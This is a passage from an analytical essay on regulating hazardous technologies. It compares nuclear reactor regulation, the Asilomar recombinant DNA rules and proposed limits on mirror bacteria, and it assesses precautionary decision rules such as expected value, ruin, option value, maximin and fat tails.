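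Experience abroad shows that reactor costs did not have to rise as they did in the United States. France built its first series of standard reactors in 65 to 90 months each, and costs rose only modestly within the series. South Korea's costs fell by about half over 25 years and then rose slightly. Pielke concludes that the rise in American costs was a policy choice, and he credits standard designs, single builders and stable rules for the better results elsewhere. Koomey and colleagues object that the Korean figures come from the country's own nuclear utility and have not been independently audited, and that costs rose from the 1970s onward in almost every other country. Even by Pielke's numbers, Japanese reactors begun after 1980 mostly cost more than those of the 1970s. Costs therefore rose in most countries, but unusually steeply in the United States. Since the countries that did better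 also had safety regulators, regulation in general cannot be the whole explanation.

The Three Mile Island accident also had effects that no rule could have prevented. The reactor had been in commercial service for about three months when it became a total loss. Investors learned that this could happen to any plant, and in the early 1980s insurance covered only a fraction of the several billion dollars that a bad accident could cost the owner. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the cause of a permanent increase in federal safety regulation and of a greater readiness among state commissions to refuse to let utilities recover operating costs. Nobody has a good way to separate these effects, because they all arrived together.

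Regulation, and especially backfitting, seems to have seriously damaged a nuclear industry that was already losing customers. Without the new rules, more of the half-built plants would probably have entered service, and at lower cost. It is much less likely that utilities would have kept ordering new plants through the 1980s.

### Fewer reactors, fewer inventions

Berthélemy (2012) measured invention in *What drives innovation in nuclear reactors technologies?* by counting patent applications on reactors in twelve countries between 1974 and 2008. He found 7,999, with a peak of 371 in 1984 and a fall to 82 in 2005. He also examined how patenting in each country varied with public research spending, reactor construction at home and abroad, cancellations, inspections, and closures ordered by the safety authority.

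Countries patented less when they canceled reactors under construction. By Berthélemy's formula, a country that canceled one 1,000-megawatt reactor would have had about a third fewer reactor patents that year. He treats cancellations as political decisions that followed Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but 41 of the 51 were American, and many of those had as much to do with weak demand and high costs as with politics. The result mostly shows that companies invent less when fewer customers are buying their product.

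Inspections were associated with more patents, and forced closures with fewer. Berthélemy thinks closer monitoring gives operators a reason to improve their equipment, whereas a closure may be a sign that an operator lacks money for either safety or research. Neither result is very firm. The closure effect disappears under one alternative statistical method, and the inspection effect becomes inconsistent when he gives more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. Still, it makes sense that a regulator who watches and asks questions would hinder invention less than one who stops construction.

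The study does not separate patents on safety from patents on cost. It also covers only reactors, so it cannot test Stirling's claim that restricting nuclear power helps renewable energy. Solar panels became much cheaper over these decades, but Koomey and colleagues attribute that to mass production in factories, which would have helped solar power whatever happened to reactors.

### Loosening the rules after 2025

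On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order also set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors and a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050.

The NRC has moved quickly since then. In March 2026 it approved a new, optional licensing route for advanced reactors that relies more than the older routes on calculating the probability of accidents. It also issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing. POWER reported that the chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to take up the final version around the turn of the year. A November 3 rule set deadlines for licensing hearings, and another, published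 two weeks later, would narrow the work of the commission's independent safety committee from February 2027.

For 50 years, users of radioactive materials have had to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are well under the legal limits. This requirement can only become stricter, because it in effect tightens whenever reducing exposure becomes cheaper. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the NRC wants to drop the requirement but keep the limits. Nieh says that this removes ambiguity without lowering the standard. The limits would stay the same, but plants would have less reason to stay far below them.

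It is too early to know whether any of this will make reactors cheaper. Four small test reactors had sustained a chain reaction by July 4, 2026, but the Department of Energy authorized them under a separate order, and they lack commercial licenses. The two most recent large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion. A Department of Energy report that Pielke cites attributes this to failed components, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and an inexperienced workforce. A faster license would fix none of these problems. Pielke would instead require the NRC to find a substantial hazard before it changes the design of a plant under construction, and the history of the 1970s and 1980s supports his proposal.

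The NRC is also losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell as saying that those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". A regulator that has to decide faster with fewer experts could miss a danger, and another accident would probably bring the strict rules back.

### Asilomar

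Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria copy such DNA as they multiply, so researchers could produce an animal gene in bulk in a flask. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Paul Berg of Stanford had already postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, because the virus caused tumors in hamsters and colleagues had asked what would happen if the bacteria got into people.

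In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would insert DNA from animal viruses. They admitted that the danger was only a possibility. The request had no legal force, but researchers appear to have complied.

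In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. The precautions were physical containment, which ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. No suitable strain existed until Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama produced one in 1976. The rule had created demand for a safety technology, much as the Montreal Protocol later did for CFC substitutes.

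The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. These bound only researchers with federal money, though companies generally followed them. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard for some months and then allowed it under a local ordinance. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to write controls into law. Many biologists lobbied against the bills and none passed, so the rules remained guidelines that the NIH could revise by itself.

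Research soon gave the NIH reason to relax its guidelines on genetic engineering. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut. Government scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found that they were far less infectious than the virus. Biologists also discovered that long stretches of unused DNA interrupt most animal genes and that bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so a stray animal gene was unlikely to work in a bacterium. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice.

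Meanwhile, several groups were racing to make human insulin. The guidelines treated natural human DNA as hazardous but were much less strict about DNA that chemists had assembled from scratch. A Harvard group that wanted to use the natural gene traveled to a high-containment military laboratory in England in 1978, but the attempt failed. Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded, built the gene chemically and announced the same year that it had made human insulin in bacteria. American regulators approved it as a medicine in October 1982. The guidelines helped steer the work toward the synthetic route, which also had scientific advantages.

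Eight years from a moratorium to an approved drug is quick. No one can say how much sooner the drug would have been approved without the rules, because every country with a strong research program had similar ones.

Watson later called the exercise a mistake and regretted signing the letter. He thought scientists had frightened the public about a danger for which they had no evidence. Later evidence supports him about the risk. Since the rules were relaxed, laboratories have done an enormous number of these experiments with little special containment, and nobody is known to have fallen ill from the recombination itself. But scientists did not know this in 1974, and some of the evidence came from experiments that the guidelines had prompted. The precautions caused a short delay and some inconvenience.

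Others thought Asilomar had not gone far enough. The organizers excluded deliberate misuse, such as biological weapons, and the ethics of altering human genes. They also left the decision mostly to people whose careers depended on the research. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared them to arsonists setting up their own fire brigade. This criticism has held up better than Watson's, because people still argue about the questions the meeting set aside. The narrow agenda may also be why 140 scientists could agree in four days.

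### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Organisms build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but no one has made a living mirror cell.

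In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included two Nobel laureates and several people who had hoped to build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape many of the defenses of people, animals and plants, and might have few natural enemies. If it could live outside the laboratory, it might spread widely, and no one would know how to remove it. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They wanted research on mirror-image drugs to continue.

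Some biochemists disagreed. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas thought it was far too early for restrictions and compared the proposal to banning the transistor because it might lead to cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image versions of the enzymes that copy DNA, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror cell was a very distant prospect and that worry about it should not stop useful work on mirror-image molecules. It is also uncertain whether a mirror cell could find enough food outside a laboratory.

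Ellington's comparison isn't very good. Cybercrime does damage that people can repair, and transistors had obvious uses from the start. The main benefits of a whole mirror cell would be satisfying scientific curiosity and possibly manufacturing mirror-image drugs, which chemists can already make by other means. Zhu's concern is more serious. The same tools, above all a mirror-image version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, could both help drug research and bring a mirror cell closer.

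Much of the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester during 2025 was about where along this path to stop. Nobody had built a mirror bacterium by the start of 2026, and a widely shared understanding among scientists and funders, rather than a treaty, held people back. That may be enough while only a few expert groups could attempt the work, but it would be weak protection if the work became cheap.

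### Why the outcomes differed

The NIH could loosen its guidelines because they were provisional and not written into statute. Each type of experiment had its own level of containment, so the NIH could lower the level for one type in response to new evidence without reconsidering the rest. Reactor rules mostly accumulated. The NRC would be blamed for the next accident but not for a plant that nobody built, so it had little reason to withdraw a requirement. Change came about 46 years after the accident, through a presidential order with a target for electricity production. Some of the old rules probably deserved to go, but tests showing that the danger is small are a better reason to loosen a rule than a production target.

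The technologies themselves account for part of the difference. A biologist can switch to a safer strain in a few weeks, but the owner of a half-built reactor has already sunk a billion dollars into concrete. Collingridge warned against technologies that come in a few huge units for this reason. The same rule-making would probably have done less damage to small, factory-built reactors, and more to biology if every experiment had taken ten years.

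It also mattered that biologists wrote the rules. They knew which precautions were practical and wanted the research to go on, so they produced rules that laboratories could work under. Chargaff's objection applies here, since people with the same interests could just as easily have written rules that were too weak. The biologists were fortunate that the danger turned out to be small. The mirror-life paper is more credible in this respect because some of the scientists who wrote it were giving up their own projects.

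In these two cases, the rules that did the most damage came after an accident, when the public was frightened and plants were half finished. The Asilomar rules were written before there were any victims or much investment to lose, and they were easier to undo. This is contrary to the common assumption that rules made in advance are the most likely to be excessive because they rest on guesses. Two cases don't prove much, and a single infected laboratory worker in 1977 might well have pushed Congress into passing one of its bills. But they suggest that setting limits early can do less harm than waiting.

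The danger of mirror bacteria is harder to study safely than the dangers of nuclear power or genetic engineering. Biologists could test recombinant bacteria in mice under containment and relax the rules step by step, and nuclear engineers learned a great deal from an accident that hurt almost nobody. Scientists can safely study the separate molecules of a mirror bacterium, but a full test would require making the organism they are worried about. A ban can be lifted if the worry proves mistaken, but if the organism is made and the worry proves correct, there may be no way to get it back.

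## Why might a possible catastrophe justify stricter limits than other harms?

Economists and philosophers give several reasons for treating a possible catastrophe, such as the spread of a mirror bacterium, more strictly than ordinary accidents or pollution. The reasons rest on different assumptions, and only some support a ban. Others support a delay, a safeguard or a cap on how widely people use the technology.

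### A small chance of a vast loss

The simplest argument uses expected value, the average of a choice's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a new chemical would bring benefits worth $1 billion. It has a 10% chance of causing a spill that costs $2 billion to clean up, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying fisheries across an ocean, a loss of $5 trillion. The spill has an expected cost of $200 million, so if it were the only risk, the chemical would be well worth having. The loss of the fisheries is 100 times less likely, but its expected cost is $5 billion, so on average the chemical does far more harm than good.

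The same arithmetic can be used to value a safeguard. If better containment cut the chance of losing the fisheries to 1 in 10,000, the expected cost of that loss would fall to $500 million and the chemical would be worth $300 million on average. A regulator should then require the containment if it costs less than $300 million, and ban the chemical if it costs more. Expected value therefore favors whichever limit gives the best average result after its own costs, whether or not that limit is a ban.

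This argument also gives catastrophes no special status, since the analyst treats the fisheries exactly like the spill. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) nevertheless argues that governments need a special rule for catastrophes, partly because people make predictable mistakes about them. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians also put off precautions when the costs are immediate and the benefits come long after they have left office. These are good reasons to push a careless government toward caution, but they don't apply to a government that already weighs the expected costs and benefits correctly.

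A stronger reason for special treatment is that harm often grows faster than the loss. A farmer who loses a tenth of the harvest every year for ten years is somewhat poorer, but one who loses the same amount of grain in a single year may starve. This is why households buy fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the average payout. A society that thinks the same way should be willing to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, though how much more depends on how strongly it dislikes risk.

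The weak point of this argument is the probability estimate. If the true chance of losing the fisheries was 1 in 10,000, the chemical was worth having without extra containment. A tenfold error in the estimate reverses the decision, and such an error is easy to make about an event that has never happened.

### Small risks that add up

A risk that looks acceptable once can become very large when repeated. If a technology has a 1% chance of causing ruin each year, the chance of avoiding ruin for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of avoiding it for 500 years is less than 1%.

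Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make this central to their case for precaution in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former trader who writes about rare events, and Read is the philosopher whose high threshold for catastrophe the first section described. They point out that each risk can look reasonable on its own, but the reason for accepting one also applies to the next. As the number of exposures grows, the probability of ruin approaches 1. They conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

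That conclusion is too strong. It holds if the risk stays the same and people keep taking it forever, but many risks shrink as people learn, and some, such as the risk of a one-time experiment, are taken only once. If the yearly chance of ruin starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance of never suffering ruin is about 82%. Even when the risk is constant, a limit that cuts it from 1% to 0.1% a year would raise the chance of surviving a century from 37% to 90%.

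Small risks add up, which supports a limit on total exposure. Suppose a regulator licenses laboratories one at a time, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of releasing a dangerous organism. Each application looks harmless on its own, but 500 such laboratories operating for 20 years have about a 63% chance of at least one release. The regulator can limit this combined risk by capping the number of laboratories or by tightening the standard as more of them open, but not by judging each application on its own merits.

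### When there is no second try

Averages can also mislead when a risk is repeated. Suppose a gambler stakes everything on each round of a game, with a 90% chance of doubling the money and a 10% chance of losing it all. The average stake grows by 80% a round, so after 20 rounds it is about 127,000 times the starting sum. But 88% of gamblers have nothing by then, and the average is high only because the other 12% each have more than a million times what they began with.

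An investor who backed thousands of separate gamblers could collect their average return, but a single gambler cannot, and neither can a civilization, since there is only one of it. Taleb and his coauthors describe ruin as an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave. Later gains can make up for an ordinary loss, but no gains follow ruin, so it makes little sense to weigh ruin against the good years that would have come after it.

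The gambler can avoid ruin without quitting. One who stakes half the money each time, at the same odds, can suffer losses but never loses everything, and the sum typically grows by about a third per round. The equivalent for a technology is to make sure that no single failure can spread to everything. Taleb and colleagues similarly recommend putting up barriers that keep mistakes local, then letting people experiment behind them. They think small amounts of nuclear energy belong under ordinary risk management because the damage from an accident stays in one region, and they say the same of vaccines. For dangers that could spread through the whole system, they accept only avoiding the activity or changing it until ruin is no longer possible.

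They go further and argue that ruin is infinitely bad. They define harm as the amount of destruction added up over the time it lasts, so destruction that lasts forever is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite, so even a tiny chance of ruin outweighs every finite gain. This makes a 1 in 10 chance of ruin exactly as bad as a 1 in a billion chance, which can't be right, and it raises the worry that almost any activity would fail the test. The argument from the absorbing barrier needs only the more modest claim that no later gain could compensate for the loss.

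People who accept this argument may still disagree about which technologies can cause ruin. Taleb and his coauthors want severe limits on genetically modified crops. They argue that natural and traditional changes to plants begin in one place, where a harmful one usually dies out, but that a company can spread one engineered variety over a large part of the world's farmland before anyone has tested its long-term effects. The economist Martin Weitzman was as worried about catastrophe, but in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) he thought disaster from such crops extremely unlikely. He reasoned that countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, and that plants altered for human convenience are unlikely to outcompete the survivors in the wild.

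Weitzman is more convincing about weeds and wild plants, and Taleb's side has a point about relying on a few varieties for so much of the food supply. Probability theory cannot settle either question, because the answers depend on biological facts. Taleb and his coauthors deny this and compare biologists to carpenters, whom nobody consults about the odds at roulette, but calculating those odds requires knowing how many pockets the wheel has.

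### The value of waiting

The ruin argument applies to a few extreme dangers, but option value applies much more widely, because it requires only that a harm be hard to undo and that people may learn more about it later. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wilderness. A developer who leaves the land alone can still build on it next year, but one who builds cannot restore the wilderness. If people might learn more about how much the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that a simple comparison of today's estimates leaves out. This is true even for someone who cares only about average outcomes and has no particular dislike of risk.

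In an illustrative example, a new technology has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 100, and a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 2,000. Waiting is assumed to reveal whether the technology is safe, but it delays the benefits and reduces the gain by 5.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +100 | −2,000 | −110 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | +95 | 0 | +85.5 |
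| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now, if people can undo the harm at a cost of 20 | +100 | −20 | +88 |

Waiting is much better than releasing the technology at once, because it gives up 5 in the likely case to avoid losing 2,000 in the unlikely one. Waiting is also much better than never releasing it. Option value is therefore an argument against both immediate release and a permanent ban, at least when people can expect to learn something by waiting.

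If the harm is reversible, releasing the technology now can be the better choice. If people can undo the damage at a cost of 20, releasing now is worth 88, which is more than waiting is worth, and it remains better at any repair cost up to 45. In such cases Thierer and More, the defenders of experiment from the first section, have the better argument. The choice also doesn't depend on knowing the exact probability of danger. With a permanent loss of 2,000, waiting is better whenever that probability exceeds about 0.25%, so experts who disagree over whether it is 2% or 20% should still agree to wait.

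The value of waiting depends heavily on the assumption that it reveals whether the technology is safe. If tests never flag a safe technology but catch a dangerous one only 80% of the time, the value of waiting falls to 45.5. If they catch it only half the time, waiting and then releasing whatever passes is worth −14.5, which is worse than never releasing it. A moratorium during which nobody learns anything postpones the gamble and makes it slightly worse.

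Biologists were able to test recombinant DNA safely before relaxing their rules, but they have no safe way to test a whole mirror bacterium. Some technologies fall between these cases because their dangers appear only in use, but while they are still small. For these, a cap on scale may be better than a complete halt, because a limited release reveals the dangers while keeping the harm small enough to repair.

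Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) turned option value into a rule, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should spend money, accept a delay or take a precaution that may turn out to be unnecessary, in order to keep the option of preventing the harm later. An investor does something similar by buying land with gold under it when mining costs too much, since owning the land allows mining to begin if the cost falls.

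*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) sums up the preference for keeping options open as "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn". The slogan fits climate change, where the harmful activity is already under way and keeping options open means cutting emissions early. It can be confusing when applied to a new technology, where keeping options open usually means waiting.

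Sunstein also concedes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody gets that oil when they would have had it. Patients who die while regulators study a medicine are a more painful example. Weitzman adds that societies can't easily recover money spent on clean energy if the spending proves unnecessary. Irreversibility alone therefore can't show whether to err toward stricter or looser limits, and regulators have to compare what each choice would close off.

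Sunstein distinguishes option value, the value of keeping the chance to change course, from another meaning of irreversibility. When a species dies out, people may feel they have lost something no amount of money or other goods could replace, even if they don't regard it as infinitely valuable. He thinks this second meaning describes some environmental losses well but does not point to any particular policy. Option value does point to a policy, but it supports only limits that governments can lift. The delay should end when the evidence comes in, and the precautions should cost less than the chance to change course is worth.

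### When nobody knows the probabilities

The conclusion of the worked example holds even if experts disagree a good deal about the 10% figure, but not if they disagree too widely. If some experts think the chance of disaster is one in a million and others think it is one in ten, the average depends entirely on whom the regulator believes. This deep uncertainty is Sunstein's remaining reason for a separate Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which governments take special precautions against worst cases.

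The best-known rule for such situations is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, only a ranking of the outcomes. In the example above, releasing the technology could end in a loss of 2,000, while the worst result of either waiting or never releasing it is zero. Maximin rules out an immediate release but ranks the other two options equally, even though waiting may bring 95 and never releasing the technology always brings nothing.

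Ignoring the good outcomes leads to odd choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first option because its worst result is better by 1. If the better circumstances had a 99% chance, the first option would average about 7 and the second nearly 15.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed four conditions under which it is still reasonable to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He adapted them from John Rawls, who had used similar reasoning about justice. Decision-makers must have no reliable way of knowing the probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The options they reject must have outcomes that they could not accept. The threats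 must also be realistic, not merely imaginable.

Of the last section's cases, mirror bacteria come close to meeting all of these conditions. Nobody can give a reliable probability that they would spread, the worst outcome would be unacceptable, and a ban would give up little. The threat is also realistic enough to have persuaded some of the scientists who had hoped to build such bacteria. Nobody could give reliable probabilities for recombinant DNA in 1974 either, but a ban would clearly have given up a lot, because the technology promised new medicines that nobody could make any other way. A permanent ban based on the worst case would have been a bad mistake.

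When its conditions hold, maximin can support an outright ban, which option value rarely does. But maximin also assumes that the cautious option is safe. If giving up the technology could also end in disaster, comparing worst cases may give no answer.

*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single decision rule can capture what precaution means, and offers a handful of precautionary practices from navigation instead. This seems right as a description of how careful people behave. A ship's captain in fog slows down, posts a lookout and keeps away from the coast without ranking worst outcomes. But a legislature voting on a ban needs some way to decide whether the case for it is good enough, and it can at least use Gardiner's conditions to work out which questions to ask.

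A rival rule, minimax regret, takes account of missed benefits. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available one, and the decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the worked example, the largest regret is 2,000 for releasing the technology now, 100 for never releasing it and 5 for waiting, so the decision-maker would wait.

Maximin and minimax regret can conflict. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that people might save by adding iron acetate, which would do some harm to the animals that drink from it. If the lake dies anyway, adding the chemical has done extra harm, so maximin favors leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret favors treating it, because letting a lake die that could have been saved would be the greater regret. Hansson thinks leaving it alone is the precautionary choice. The economists Chisholm and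 Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

There is also a middle way between deciding by averages and deciding by worst cases. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that precaution rests better on a dislike of risk than on a dislike of unknown probabilities, and that such views can give worst cases extra weight without ignoring other outcomes. One way to do this is to start from the value of the worst outcome and add the possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. Suppose the technology in the example had a 4% chance of danger. Releasing it now would be worth 16 on average. A cautious person might square the 96% chance of safety, which gives about 92%, and use that figure to weight the improvement from −2,000 to 100. Releasing it would then be worth about −65, so this person would refuse a gamble that someone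 who cared only about averages would take. A difficulty is that the theory doesn't specify how cautious to be.

### Fat tails

Weitzman still used expected-value analysis under deep uncertainty, and asked what happens to expected value when people have to estimate the probability of a disaster from limited evidence.

One answer depends on the tails of a probability distribution, meaning its extreme outcomes. People's weights have thin tails because nobody weighs ten times as much as an average adult, while wealth has fat tails because one person can own more than millions of others combined. Taleb and his coauthors use this comparison to explain why, in some fields, a single event can do more damage than all the others put together.

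Weitzman showed that uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary raises the estimated chance of extreme ones. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve with a known average. If its spread is also known, the chance of a result more than five times the spread above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If someone has to estimate the spread from ten observations, the true spread may be larger than the estimate, and allowing for this raises the chance to about 1 in 3,700. The middle of the curve hardly changes, but the extreme outcome becomes more than 900 times as likely. More data would narrow the gap, but nobody has data on events far outside past experience.

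In the economic model, losses become more painful as people get poorer. Weitzman combined this assumption with fat tails and found that, as disasters get worse, their harm grows faster than their probability shrinks. Including more extreme disasters therefore keeps raising the expected loss, which has no upper limit unless the economist imposes one. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

To get a usable answer, Weitzman set a floor based on how much people value survival compared with consumption. Ordinary estimates put the value of a human life at roughly 100 times what a person consumes in a year, and he suggested that the figure for civilization as a whole might be 1,000 or more. With a standard assumption about risk aversion, consuming a fraction C of today's amount then has a value of 1,001 − 1/C, and extinction has a value of zero. Today's consumption is therefore worth 1,000, and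 either a 0.5% chance of extinction or a cut in consumption to a sixth of today's amount lowers that to 995. On these assumptions, a society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% risk. If survival is worth only 100 times yearly consumption, the figure is 33%.

Both answers are startling, and, as Weitzman admitted, they differ only because of a number that nobody can measure. He thought governments would have to judge case by case how far the theorem matters, and he didn't conclude that they should freeze all progress. His firmer conclusion was that economists can't set small, uncertain probabilities to zero, as many climate models in effect did. This supports more protection against disaster than a calculation from the most likely outcomes would suggest, but it doesn't establish how much more or show that it should take the form of a ban.

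The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who had built some of the best-known climate models, thought the theorem depended on special assumptions (*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, 2010). The model treats the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. Under the model, it would be worth spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of it hitting the Earth were a decimal point followed by a million zeros and a one. No society behaves this way, and none should. Nordhaus also showed that the calculation breaks down only if the tails are very fat or the aversion to risk is very strong. The tails he found in historical data on economic collapses did not seem fat enough.

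Nordhaus nevertheless agreed that extreme events often matter, and used earthquakes to distinguish three cases. Suppose a building code forbids houses within 100 meters of a fault, based on the worst earthquake expected in a century. Officials can then work out what the distance would be if they planned for rarer earthquakes. If it stays close to 100 meters, they can ignore the extremes. If it rises but levels off at 200 meters, they should take the extremes into account. Under the dismal theorem, the safe distance would keep growing with every rarer earthquake they considered. Nordhaus thought most real problems were like the first two cases.

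Weitzman (2011) told critics of the theorem that he was far more committed to its basic ideas than to its technical details. That is sensible, because the infinite expected loss is the least useful part of his work. Without that result, ignorance about a risk still fattens the tails of its probability distribution. This is a good reason to ask for more safety when a technology is new than when it is familiar, even if nobody has yet seen it do any harm.

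Another of Nordhaus's objections applies well beyond climate change. The theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no policy that could change it. If nobody could deflect an asteroid, its consequences would not affect what we should do. Likewise, the case for a limit depends on how much of the danger the limit removes, rather than on the size of the danger. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance would still be 0.8% if one country gave it up while the others carried on. That country's ban would remove only a fifth of the risk, and the country would lose all the technology's benefits.

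## Could the same reasoning justify banning almost anything?

People can imagine a way for almost any invention to end in disaster. If that were enough to justify a ban, the case against mirror bacteria would also apply to vaccines, computers and the electricity grid. The same reasoning would count against doing without those three technologies, since that could end in disaster too.

### Risks on every side

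Sunstein (2002) made this complaint in *The Paralyzing Principle*, before he proposed his own principles for catastrophes. He accepted weak versions of precaution, such as the Rio Declaration, but objected to the strong version. He took it to require regulation of any risk to health, safety or the environment that is at least minimally plausible scientifically, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argued that this principle gives no guidance, because it forbids both regulating and not regulating.

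A limit can cause harm by depriving people of something that would have saved them, as when patients die waiting for a new medicine. It can also push people toward substitutes with dangers of their own, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. Regulation also costs money, which can leave people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.

Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water shows how these effects can combine so that "better safe than sorry" supports both a stricter limit and the existing one. Regulators were considering a cut in the permitted level from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, keeping the old level would cause more than 100 deaths a year. The new level would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year. Sunstein cites estimates that society loses one life, through lower incomes, for every $7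 million to $50 million it spends on regulation. On those figures, the stricter level would itself cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher water bills would drive households to private wells, which contain more arsenic.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appears to work only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones and tend to assume that nature is benign. He writes that some people very likely put themselves in more danger during the October 2002 sniper attacks around Washington by driving farther to feel safe.

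The arsenic figures also suggest that regulators could avoid this problem by comparing the risks. The stricter level is worthwhile on any of these estimates if it saves 100 lives, but only on the most favorable one if it saves six. Sunstein wants regulators to weigh risks this way, and for arsenic he is surely right.

Some defenders of precaution reply that they never meant it for such cases. An essay on Rupert Read's website, *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, gives the example of crossing a road. At worst, a car kills the pedestrian, which falls far short of the systemic ruin for which Read reserves precaution. Most choices carry no risk of such ruin either way, so limiting precaution to those that do removes most of the paralysis. The problem remains when both acting and not acting could end in catastrophe.

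The philosopher Steve Clarke (2009), in *New technologies, common sense and the paradoxical precautionary principle*, agrees that Gardiner's version of precaution, which uses maximin only under special conditions, avoids the contradiction. But he argues that it fits far fewer cases than supporters of strong precaution usually have in mind. Clarke has also applied the objection to proposals to halt research on artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering because of catastrophic scenarios. He argues that any version of the principle strong enough to support such restrictions contradicts itself.

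His dilemma works against the Wingspread statement, which covers any threat of harm. It is less effective against a rule that applies to very few dangers but allows strong measures against them. Clarke is right that such a rule covers much less, but that seems to me an advantage, because a rule that applied everywhere would be paralyzing.

### The price of avoiding the worst case

Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two options whose odds nobody knows. One brings either $100 or getting shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Almost anyone would take the second, but the choice is easy because caution costs at most $50.

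Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, objects that governments can rarely avoid a catastrophe by giving up so little. (Economists call deep uncertainty "Knightian" after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921.) If avoiding a catastrophe costs a dollar, people will pay it without needing a philosophical argument. Avoiding the worst case of every possible pandemic could mean ordering everyone to stay at home indefinitely. Avoiding the worst case of artificial intelligence would mean giving up what Sunstein expects to be extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

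Maximin can go wrong even when the stakes are small. Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, with unknown odds. A regulator following maximin would ban it, since a ban loses nothing. He also imagines a society that faces a long list of potential catastrophes and can remove each at a high price. If there were twenty and the society could afford to remove ten, following maximin would lead it to spend everything on speculative dangers and have nothing left for an epidemic with a 90% chance of killing a million people.

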